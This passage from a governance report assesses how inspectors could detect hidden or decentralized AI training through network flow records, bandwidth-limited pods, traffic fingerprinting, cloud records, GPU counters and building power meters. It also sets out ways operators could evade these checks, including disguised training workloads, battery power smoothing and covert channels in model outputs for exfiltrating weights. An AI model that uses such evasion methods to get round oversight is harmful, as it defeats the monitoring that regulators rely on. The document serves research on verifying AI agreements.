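The features are also better at detecting some kinds of training than others. Few ordinary applications would combine Covenant-72B's fixed interval, constant amounts of data and 16-to-one ratio of downloads to uploads. Smoothed traffic in the style of Decoupled DiLoCo has no bursts. Only its steady, two-way volume would distinguish it from a camera's traffic, and a busy database could easily look the same.

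### Destination as evidence

Providers can sometimes recognise an application by where its traffic goes, without analysing the traffic's pattern. Saidi and colleagues did this for smart-home devices by listing the servers that each product contacts and then looking for those addresses in a provider's sampled flow records.

In any one hour, sampling left only about 16% of the contacted addresses visible, but that included more than 75% of the busiest tenth, and missing addresses turned up over time. The method recognised 72% of the detectable devices within an hour of active use and 93% within a day. It found at least one of the products on about 20% of the provider's 15 million lines. The evidence on false alarms is thinner. In a second run on the researchers' own line, with only some of the devices switched on, the method flagged none of the devices that were off.

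This approach works only if the servers have addresses of their own. Of the 434 domain names that Saidi and colleagues considered specific to these devices, 202 shared their addresses with unrelated services. The researchers had to leave out products that depended on shared addresses, including Apple TV and Google Home. The same problem would apply to a Covenant-72B participant, because Cloudflare's addresses serve a large part of the web. Pluralis-8B participants would have been easier to find, because a provider that knew the addresses of the company's averaging machines could have listed the customers who contacted them.

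### Hosts that move in step

An investigator without a list of destinations can still look for internet lines that behave alike. Covenant-72B's participants, for example, began their uploads at the same time.

For a rough estimate of how much this could help, suppose all 110,000 false alarms come from lines with regular bursts, at intervals between 5 and 60 minutes. A day of one-minute records is enough to determine a line's interval to within about a second and the start of its bursts to within a minute. That makes about 107,000 distinguishable schedules, or roughly one false alarm for each. If ordinary customers chose their schedules at random, a group of ten or more lines on the same schedule would arise by chance in fewer than 2% of searches, so such a group would be strong evidence even though each alarm alone is weak evidence.

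Ordinary customers don't choose their schedules at random. Thousands of them run a job every hour, on the hour, so a group on a round-numbered schedule would mean very little. A group that repeats every 21 minutes and 10 seconds would be much more suspicious.

Small timing irregularities could be even stronger evidence of a shared training run. If the length of Covenant-72B's exchanges varied by ten seconds from round to round, the start of the bursts would shift by more than a minute over a day, and every participant's bursts would shift together. Unrelated backups that happened to start in step would either soon drift apart or keep starting at fixed times.

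Other systems also produce synchronized traffic. A new Bitcoin block appears about every ten minutes on average, at irregular times, and reaches nodes all over the world within seconds, but it involves much less data than training. Software updates start downloads on millions of machines at once, but without the uploads that training produces. Copies of a large database that exchange changes in rounds would be much harder to distinguish from training.

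The main obstacle is that the participants are customers of different providers. About 20 took part in Covenant-72B at a time. If ten providers of equal size each served two of them, each provider would have to spot two customers on the same schedule. In the example above, each provider would have 11,000 false alarms and would find about 500 such pairs by chance. Only the providers' combined records would show a group of 20. Those records would still omit participants abroad, so a national authority might see only a fraction of an international run.

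To combine their data, providers would need to share only the times of bursts on the lines they had already flagged, a few tens of megabytes a day for the whole country. The law is a much bigger obstacle than the volume of data, because providers would be sharing information about the behaviour of more than 100,000 customers, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with training.

### The precedent of cryptocurrency mining

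Operators of national networks already search flow records for cryptocurrency mining, a kind of distributed computation in which computers compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn coins. Most miners join a pool, whose servers hand out work and collect the results. Like training, mining involves heavy local computation and regular, often encrypted exchanges with a coordinator. Universities and companies look for it because miners use their electricity, sometimes through malware.

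*How to Detect Cryptocurrency Miners?* (Veselý and Žádník, 2019) tested a classifier on traffic from the Czech national research network. The data came from three organisations with more than 50,000 users, and each example combined all the flows between a client and one service on a server. There were 273 mining examples and 356,574 others. The classifier found 95.3% of the mining examples and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the others, or about 260 true alarms and 9,270 false ones. Fewer than 3% of its alarms were correct, even though mining was about 77 times as common in this data as training would be in the national example.

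Veselý and Žádník solved this problem with a program that contacted the server behind each suspicious connection, pretended to be a miner and requested work, which a real pool server would send. They report no remaining errors for the complete system, which shows how much it depended on this probing step, but they used the same system to label the data, so the result doesn't measure its accuracy. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two steps for encrypted mining and reports that probing reduces false positives to below 5%, from an industry average of about 30%, in tests with roughly equal amounts of mining and other traffic.

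A later system for the same Czech network, described in *Crypto-currency miner detection from extended IP flow data* (Plný, 2022), combines three kinds of evidence without probing. The first is the text of messages in Stratum, the usual mining protocol, which many miners still send unencrypted. The second is the server's name, which may contain words like "pool" and is often visible at the start of an encrypted connection. The third is a classifier that uses packet counts, sizes and timing. The table shows which evidence produced the alarms in a test with about two million flows.

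| Evidence | Correct detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stratum text | 567,138 | 0 |
| Server name and classifier | 937 | 1,243 |
| Classifier alone | 53,126 | 80 |

Readable protocol text accounted for 91% of the correct detections. For the 123,997 mining flows where detection depended on the classifier alone, it found only 43%, because Plný had set a very strict threshold to limit false alarms for network administrators. It wrongly flagged 0.009% of other flows. If the same rates held per line in the national example, the classifier would raise 430 true alarms and about 9,000 false ones.

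Plný installed the system on the live network, which serves half a million users. In its first month it raised almost 100,000 alerts, and administrators found only one to be false. However, all but around 300 of the alerts came from Stratum text, and Plný adds that many miners undoubtedly remained undetected.

*Enhancing DeCrypto* (Koumar, Plný and Čejka, 2023) improved the system further by adding a classifier for periodic timing, based on the Lomb-Scargle periodogram. The share of mining flows detected rose from 85% to 92%, with 6 false alarms among about 683,000 non-mining flows. That is a false-positive rate of 0.0009%, slightly lower than the rate required for even odds in the national search. However, mining made up more than a third of the flows in this test, and the rate describes the whole system, which still used Stratum text and server names. The non-mining flows also came from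 a research network, where the mix of backups and business traffic may differ from a commercial provider's.

The largest search relied on lists of domains and address patterns that researchers had taken from known mining code. For *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020), a European mobile provider with tens of millions of subscribers used these lists to look for websites that mine cryptocurrency in visitors' browsers. Such lists can be very effective against known services, but Koumar and colleagues point out that they are never complete and that one address can host several services.

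Training has no counterpart to most of this evidence. It has no standard protocol that sends recognisable text, and a private coordinator that requires a password or key wouldn't give work to a stranger. The classifier and the search for periodic behaviour still apply, but the classifier was the weakest part of the Czech system when it worked alone. Training does have one advantage for detection, because a language-model run moves gigabytes, while mining packets are small and few.

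### Public networks and private runs

Shi and colleagues distinguish public pools, which anyone can join, from private ones, which serve a single organisation. Veselý and Žádník built a public catalogue of pool servers from the pools' own websites. It lacks private pools because they don't publish their addresses. One of these private pools, run by the company Bitfury, accounted for about 3% of Bitcoin mining at the time.

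Decentralized training divides in the same way. Public projects have to tell strangers how to connect. An authority could follow the instructions, join as a participant and record the addresses its machine contacts. For a run like Pluralis-8B, this would give providers a list of destinations to look for. It would be less useful for Covenant-72B because of the shared storage. In both cases, the authority would already know that the run existed and could ask the organisers about the model and its compute. It would use traffic records for the narrower purpose of identifying which customers in the country take part.

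Because a private run publishes nothing, the provider has no list of destinations, no server that answers a probe and no outside confirmation that an alarm was right. It would have to rely on the volume, rhythm and synchrony of traffic, with the error rates described above. The closest substitute for a probe is to ask the company that hosts the suspicious machine about it. Hosting companies could answer more easily if the law required them to verify large customers' identities and stated purposes. Ansari considers such checks technically straightforward for a single company but difficult to coordinate across several, since a customer can divide its work among them.

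*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the only published assessment of provider monitoring for this purpose, rates the effectiveness of provider monitoring as very low and calls for more research into whether any detection method is feasible. That rating seems right for a single provider looking for a private run among all its customers. It may be too pessimistic for public runs and for providers that can combine their records, where there are far fewer candidates or much stronger evidence.

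## Monitoring the boundary of a known data centre

Monitoring a known data centre is easier than a national search because the inspector does not have to find the site. The operator declares what the chips are doing, typically inference (running finished models for customers), and the inspector only has to check whether the declaration is true. The inspector also chooses where to measure, for example where cables enter the building or between groups of chips.

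False alarms also matter much less here. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate will raise about five false alarms if an inspector uses it to monitor 500 sites, and a small team could visit all five.

An inspector can limit traffic as well as watch it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include restrictions on bandwidth or delay. It concludes that as the compute needed to break an agreement shrinks, checking known sites costs more because there are more of them, but remains feasible. Finding hidden sites becomes infeasible first. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but a site with a few racks looks like any other building. The analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which most participants in Pluralis-8B used.

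### Limits on traffic between servers

Inference needs far less communication between servers than training does. A group of chips answering customers' questions receives and returns text, and its answers don't depend on other groups, whereas replicas in a training run have to exchange model updates.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data training and inference produce for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. If training replicas exchange gradients every ten seconds at 16 bits per number, each replica's combined incoming and outgoing traffic exceeds 260 gigabytes per second. During inference, a group of 72 GPUs that generates 10,000 tokens per second per GPU produces only about 1.4 megabytes of text per second.

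Their project, supervised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also measured the difference on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. They trained two small language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, and ran finished models that generate text, images and video.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Text generation | about 10 kilobytes per second |
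| Image generation | up to 700 kilobytes per second |
| Training, exchange at every step | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | almost none, with peaks of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which is high enough for image generation but would make ordinary training far too slow. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its peak traffic rates were still far above the limit, so the monitoring software flagged it.

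The DiLoCo run in that test sent far larger messages than current methods require, so the test doesn't show that the limit would stop low-communication training in general. With the compression used in Covenant-72B, the pseudo-gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model would be about 0.22 gigabytes. Sending it at 1 megabyte per second would take less than four minutes, so two servers that exchanged updates every 20 minutes would lose less than a fifth of their speed. The same limit would be much more effective against a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, because message size grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

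The limit would also interfere with ordinary work. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take 39 hours to load at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for rare one-way transfers, or a trusted server that checks the weights before passing them on. They didn't test reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small share of the weights, both of which need less communication than ordinary training.

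Their prototype is also software running on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily report false numbers. Reliably enforcing a limit would need hardware that the inspector trusts. They cite a separate prototype by the company Amodo that enforces such limits in network hardware.

### Pods too small to hold the model

Lucid Computing's 2026 design, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, deals with low-communication training by dividing a data centre into groups of chips, called pods, that are too small to hold a new frontier model during training. It does this because DiLoCo needs each replica to hold a full copy of the model.

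In the company's example, a pod is one rack with 72 GPUs and 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory. This is enough to run a trained model with 6 trillion parameters, which is the company's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable. Training takes much more memory than inference because the chips must also store gradients and the optimiser's state. At 8 bytes per parameter, training a model ten times the size of Fable would need 480 terabytes, or the memory of 36 pods.

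A device on each pod's connection to the outside limits traffic to 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid Computing derived this limit from the most traffic that inference could need. A pod can read at most about 450,000 tokens per second, which is 1.8 megabytes of plain text, or 5 to 6 megabytes with the usual packaging. Requests full of images could raise this to 60 megabytes per second, still less than half the limit.

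Pods can't contact one another directly. All requests pass through a router that assigns each one to a random pod, so a pod that holds one pipeline stage can't direct its activations to the pod that holds the next stage.

The company estimates that these restrictions would make training the larger model at least 350 times less efficient, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. The operator would therefore need that many times more chips or time. The figures come from an analysis by an AI model, but the main one is easy to check.

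Without restrictions, each pod would do its share of the work for 12,000 tokens per second. With 36 pipeline stages, every token crosses 35 boundaries on the way forward and 35 on the way back. Each crossing carries 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes, or 32,768 bytes. Per pod, this comes to

12,000 × 70 × 32,768 bytes ≈ 27.5 gigabytes per second

The limit allows 0.125 gigabytes, so training would be about 220 times slower. Random routing would slow it further because only about one pod in 36 holds the stage that a message needs to reach. Reaching it takes 36 attempts on average, and every failed attempt uses up another pod's limited bandwidth. Together, these would make training almost 8,000 times slower (220 × 36), near the top of the company's range.

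The result depends heavily on how much memory the operator can use and how far the activations can be compressed. The table shows the result under assumptions that increasingly favour the operator.

| Assumption | Stages | Slowdown from the limit alone | With random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory only, no compression | 36 | 220 times | 7,900 times |
| All fast memory in the rack | 16 | 94 times | 1,500 times |
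| The same, with 4-fold compression | 16 | 24 times | 380 times |
| The same, with 100-fold compression | 16 | none | 15 times |

The third row roughly matches the company's minimum of 350. At that level, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 10,000 pods, or 720,000 GPUs, for about four years.

Lucid Computing's analysis doesn't include the last row. It considers at most 8-fold compression and treats even that as unproven for large models. Pluralis-8B was trained with activations compressed 100-fold, but it was about 7,000 times smaller than the model in this example, and nobody has shown that the method works for a model this large. If it did, the slowdown would fall to about 15-fold, which might not deter a government. Lucid Computing lists better compression among the developments that could weaken its design.

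Random routing provides most of the remaining protection, so the company recommends that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, moving a pod's share of the training data structures to its new place through the limited connection would take 30 to 70 hours.

The design doesn't aim to stop a pod from training models that fit within it. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, a single pod would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months without sending anything to other pods. A pod might also be able to join a decentralized run, since participants in Covenant-72B downloaded an average of just under 200 megabits per second, a fifth of what the limit allows. The company says the router and the limit would also prevent pods from working together efficiently on smaller models, but its calculation doesn't cover smaller models.

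Honest operators would have to change how they work. Programs that let a model search the web or run code would have to move outside the pods. Each request would have to include the whole conversation so far, because consecutive requests may reach different pods. Debugging and research would become much harder. The company hasn't yet built the system, but plans to test a prototype against people who try to defeat it.

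### Fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves

Limits on traffic volume can't stop a training run whose messages are small enough to stay under them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from Oxford, proposes placing a device on the lines into and out of a data centre to check the content of the traffic instead.

The device computes a hash of each block of traffic. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the data does, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The inspector receives only the hashes and the times, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and demands the matching data. The operator can't substitute other data, because the substitute would have a different hash. A separate, secure computer cluster then repeats the declared work and checks that the same inputs produce the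 same outputs, without showing either to the inspector.

A pseudo-gradient of any size would fail this check, because no declared customer request would produce it. The proposal could therefore be much more effective against low-communication training than a volume limit.

The inspector and the operator don't trust each other's equipment, so the design lets each side watch the other's. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give both a copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, who can check that the hashes are correct. The device also overwrites unused fields in packet headers and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the fields nor the packets' timing can carry a hidden message.

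Model outputs are harder to clean. Because of small rounding differences, repeating the same computation doesn't always give exactly the same text. The check has to tolerate this variation, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token in it. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This rate is also more than three times the average upload rate of a Covenant-72B participant. It is a worst case, since the cluster would have to work at full capacity with the operator controlling every output. Inference software that always produces identical results, which some developers have already released, would remove most of this hidden capacity.

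Even a perfect device at the boundary would only stop an operator from getting a model out of the building or exchanging updates with other sites, not from training the model inside. Inspectors would also have to monitor the building physically to make sure that no other cable or radio link exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but it describes only a design and reports no experimental test.

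### Pooling the records of cloud companies

Cloud companies own the buildings that they would have to monitor, so they don't need a special device at the boundary. As Ansari notes, they already record hardware, hours, power draw and bandwidth. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) adds that providers measure the volume of data that enters and leaves, and that some record how busy each chip is. For billing, they keep customers' names, addresses and payment details. They don't record customers' code or data.

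Seferis and Fist argue that these records would expose a developer who splits a run among several providers to stay below a legal threshold. Each provider would first check every job against thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. It would classify a job that exceeds all three as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two as possible training.

The providers would then combine their records for each customer. They would add up the compute of successive jobs, since a developer can stop a run at one provider and continue it at another. They would also add up the compute of simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If any total exceeded the legal threshold, an inspector would examine those jobs more closely.

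To catch the parts of a split run, the first screening needs a much lower compute threshold than the legal one. Seferis and Fist suggest screening at 10²⁴ operations if the legal threshold is 10²⁶. A developer would then have to split a run just above the legal threshold into more than 100 equal parts to keep each part below the screening threshold. That many parts is plausible, since Pluralis-8B had 330 nodes, although its total compute was far below any legal threshold.

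The argument relies on the parts of a training run having to communicate. Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to remain visible even if developers reduce it 1,000-fold, because a frontier model's updates are large and sent at regular intervals. Covenant-72B supports this. Infrequent exchanges and compression together reduced its traffic about 4,400-fold, but each participant still uploaded 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, which a cloud provider would easily see in its records.

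Linking the participants to one another is harder. The proposed method combines jobs from the same customer and counts the data that jobs send each other. Covenant-72B's participants joined independently and exchanged files through shared storage, so the method would have treated them as unrelated. Providers could also look for customers whose uploads start at the same time. This would be easier than in a national search because they could compare only customers with AI chips.

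Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. This is reasonable for the largest runs, but many smaller companies rent out machines with eight GPUs, and participants may own their machines. The method would fail completely for parts that exchange almost no data, such as expert blocks that developers train separately and combine at the end. Seferis and Fist acknowledge this, and note that nobody has shown that such training works for frontier models.

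### What the chips themselves reveal

Pooling records helps only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a provider could do this with counters that NVIDIA GPUs already have. Once a second, they recorded nine values, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the data moving to and from the chip, none of which shows what the customer is computing.

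The test covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included language-model training, inference, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It found 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work.

The test is fairer than most tests on network traffic, because it included many kinds of ordinary computing. But well over half of the runs were training. If only one job in 100 were training and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. This may still be enough for a cloud company, which can ask its customers about their work.

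The researchers also disguised training in 20 ways and tested the classifier on disguises it hadn't seen before. It still caught at least 99.6% of the training spread over several GPUs. On single GPUs, the hardest disguises, designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, reduced detection to between 43% and 87%. Computing the gradients takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, which makes it harder to disguise.

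An outside inspector can't trust a suspected operator's counters the way a cloud company can trust its own, because the operator controls the software that reads them and could replay values from an earlier, permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that inspections would require chips with tamper-resistant counters and signed reports.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 GPU instead of using the counters, and measured the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on language models it hadn't seen. Training was easiest to recognise by the brief drop in power use at the end of each step, when the weights are updated.

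Four ways of disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier was tested on each disguise after being trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the remaining one. Adding a rule that looks for the power drop raised this to at least 98%. All the recordings came from the same GPU, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on others. Inspectors would also need physical access to every GPU they monitor.

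### A power meter for the whole building

A meter on the building's power supply is much easier to install and protect than a sensor on every chip. It might also be enough, since such a meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues.

In ordinary training, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange gradients, using about 30% less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Inference doesn't produce this pattern because requests start and finish at different times.

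The rhythm of a real run drifts. All the chips wait for the slowest one, so an overheated GPU or a congested cable can slow every step for minutes or hours. A test that looks for a fixed frequency can miss a drifting rhythm. If the rhythm varies between 0.8 and 1.2 cycles per second, its power is spread over the frequencies in between, and none of them stands out. In the simulation, such a test found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, 59% when the typical drift was 0.1 cycles per second, and 23% when it was 0.4.

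Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, called Viterbi tracking. They divide each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds, short enough that the rhythm barely changes within one. For each piece, they calculate how strongly each of 23 frequencies stands out from the rest. This contrast is the natural logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median power. The program then finds the path from piece to piece with the highest score:

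score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / 36

The subtraction penalises jumps. A path that connects random peaks has to jump back and forth, so it loses more points than one that follows a slowly drifting rhythm.

For example, a rhythm ten times as strong as the median has a contrast of 2.3. If it moves by one step in every other piece, its score falls by about 0.5 to 1.8, about twice the alarm threshold of 0.91. In a sample recording of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold. The tracker found every run with a drift of up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second.

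The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing meters are far too slow, but the equipment would not need to be unusual.

Of eight kinds of disguise, only extreme variation in the work per step hid most recordings from the tracker. In tests with a very small language model, the most effective version needed 93% more compute to reach the same model quality, and another version needed 267% more. Against the most effective version, the meter detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Monitoring for longer would detect few more, because nearly all of the runs still undetected after a day looked too much like inference for the test ever to flag them.

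The detection rates may not carry over to a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers had to design the simulated inference themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. An operator could also install batteries that smooth the building's power use, perhaps without intending to hide anything. The inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

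Even a perfect tracker would detect only a periodic schedule, which workloads other than training can also produce. Processing a large batch of documents with a finished model can create a similar rhythm, as can a scientific program that repeats the same calculation. Some hardware also has its own rhythm. For example, the power control of an A100 GPU oscillates at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the GPU's load varies. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of such known rhythms for each building.

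For decentralized training, power has an important advantage over network traffic because inner steps affect a site's power use but leave no trace on the network. But the published tracker would probably miss these steps in the runs described earlier, because it looks for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, while each inner step took about 40 seconds in Covenant-72B and about 23 in INTELLECT-1. An inspector could search for slower rhythms, but each piece of the recording would have to be much longer than 16 seconds.

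Measuring power use as well as network traffic may make the exchange between sites easier to find. Covenant-72B's participants stopped computing for about 70 seconds in every 21 minutes while they exchanged data, so their power use should have dropped whenever their network traffic surged. An ordinary backup doesn't require the GPUs to stop. An inspector who saw power drop as traffic surged dozens of times a day would have much better evidence of training than either record could provide alone. Newer methods that continue training during the exchange would remove the drop in power.
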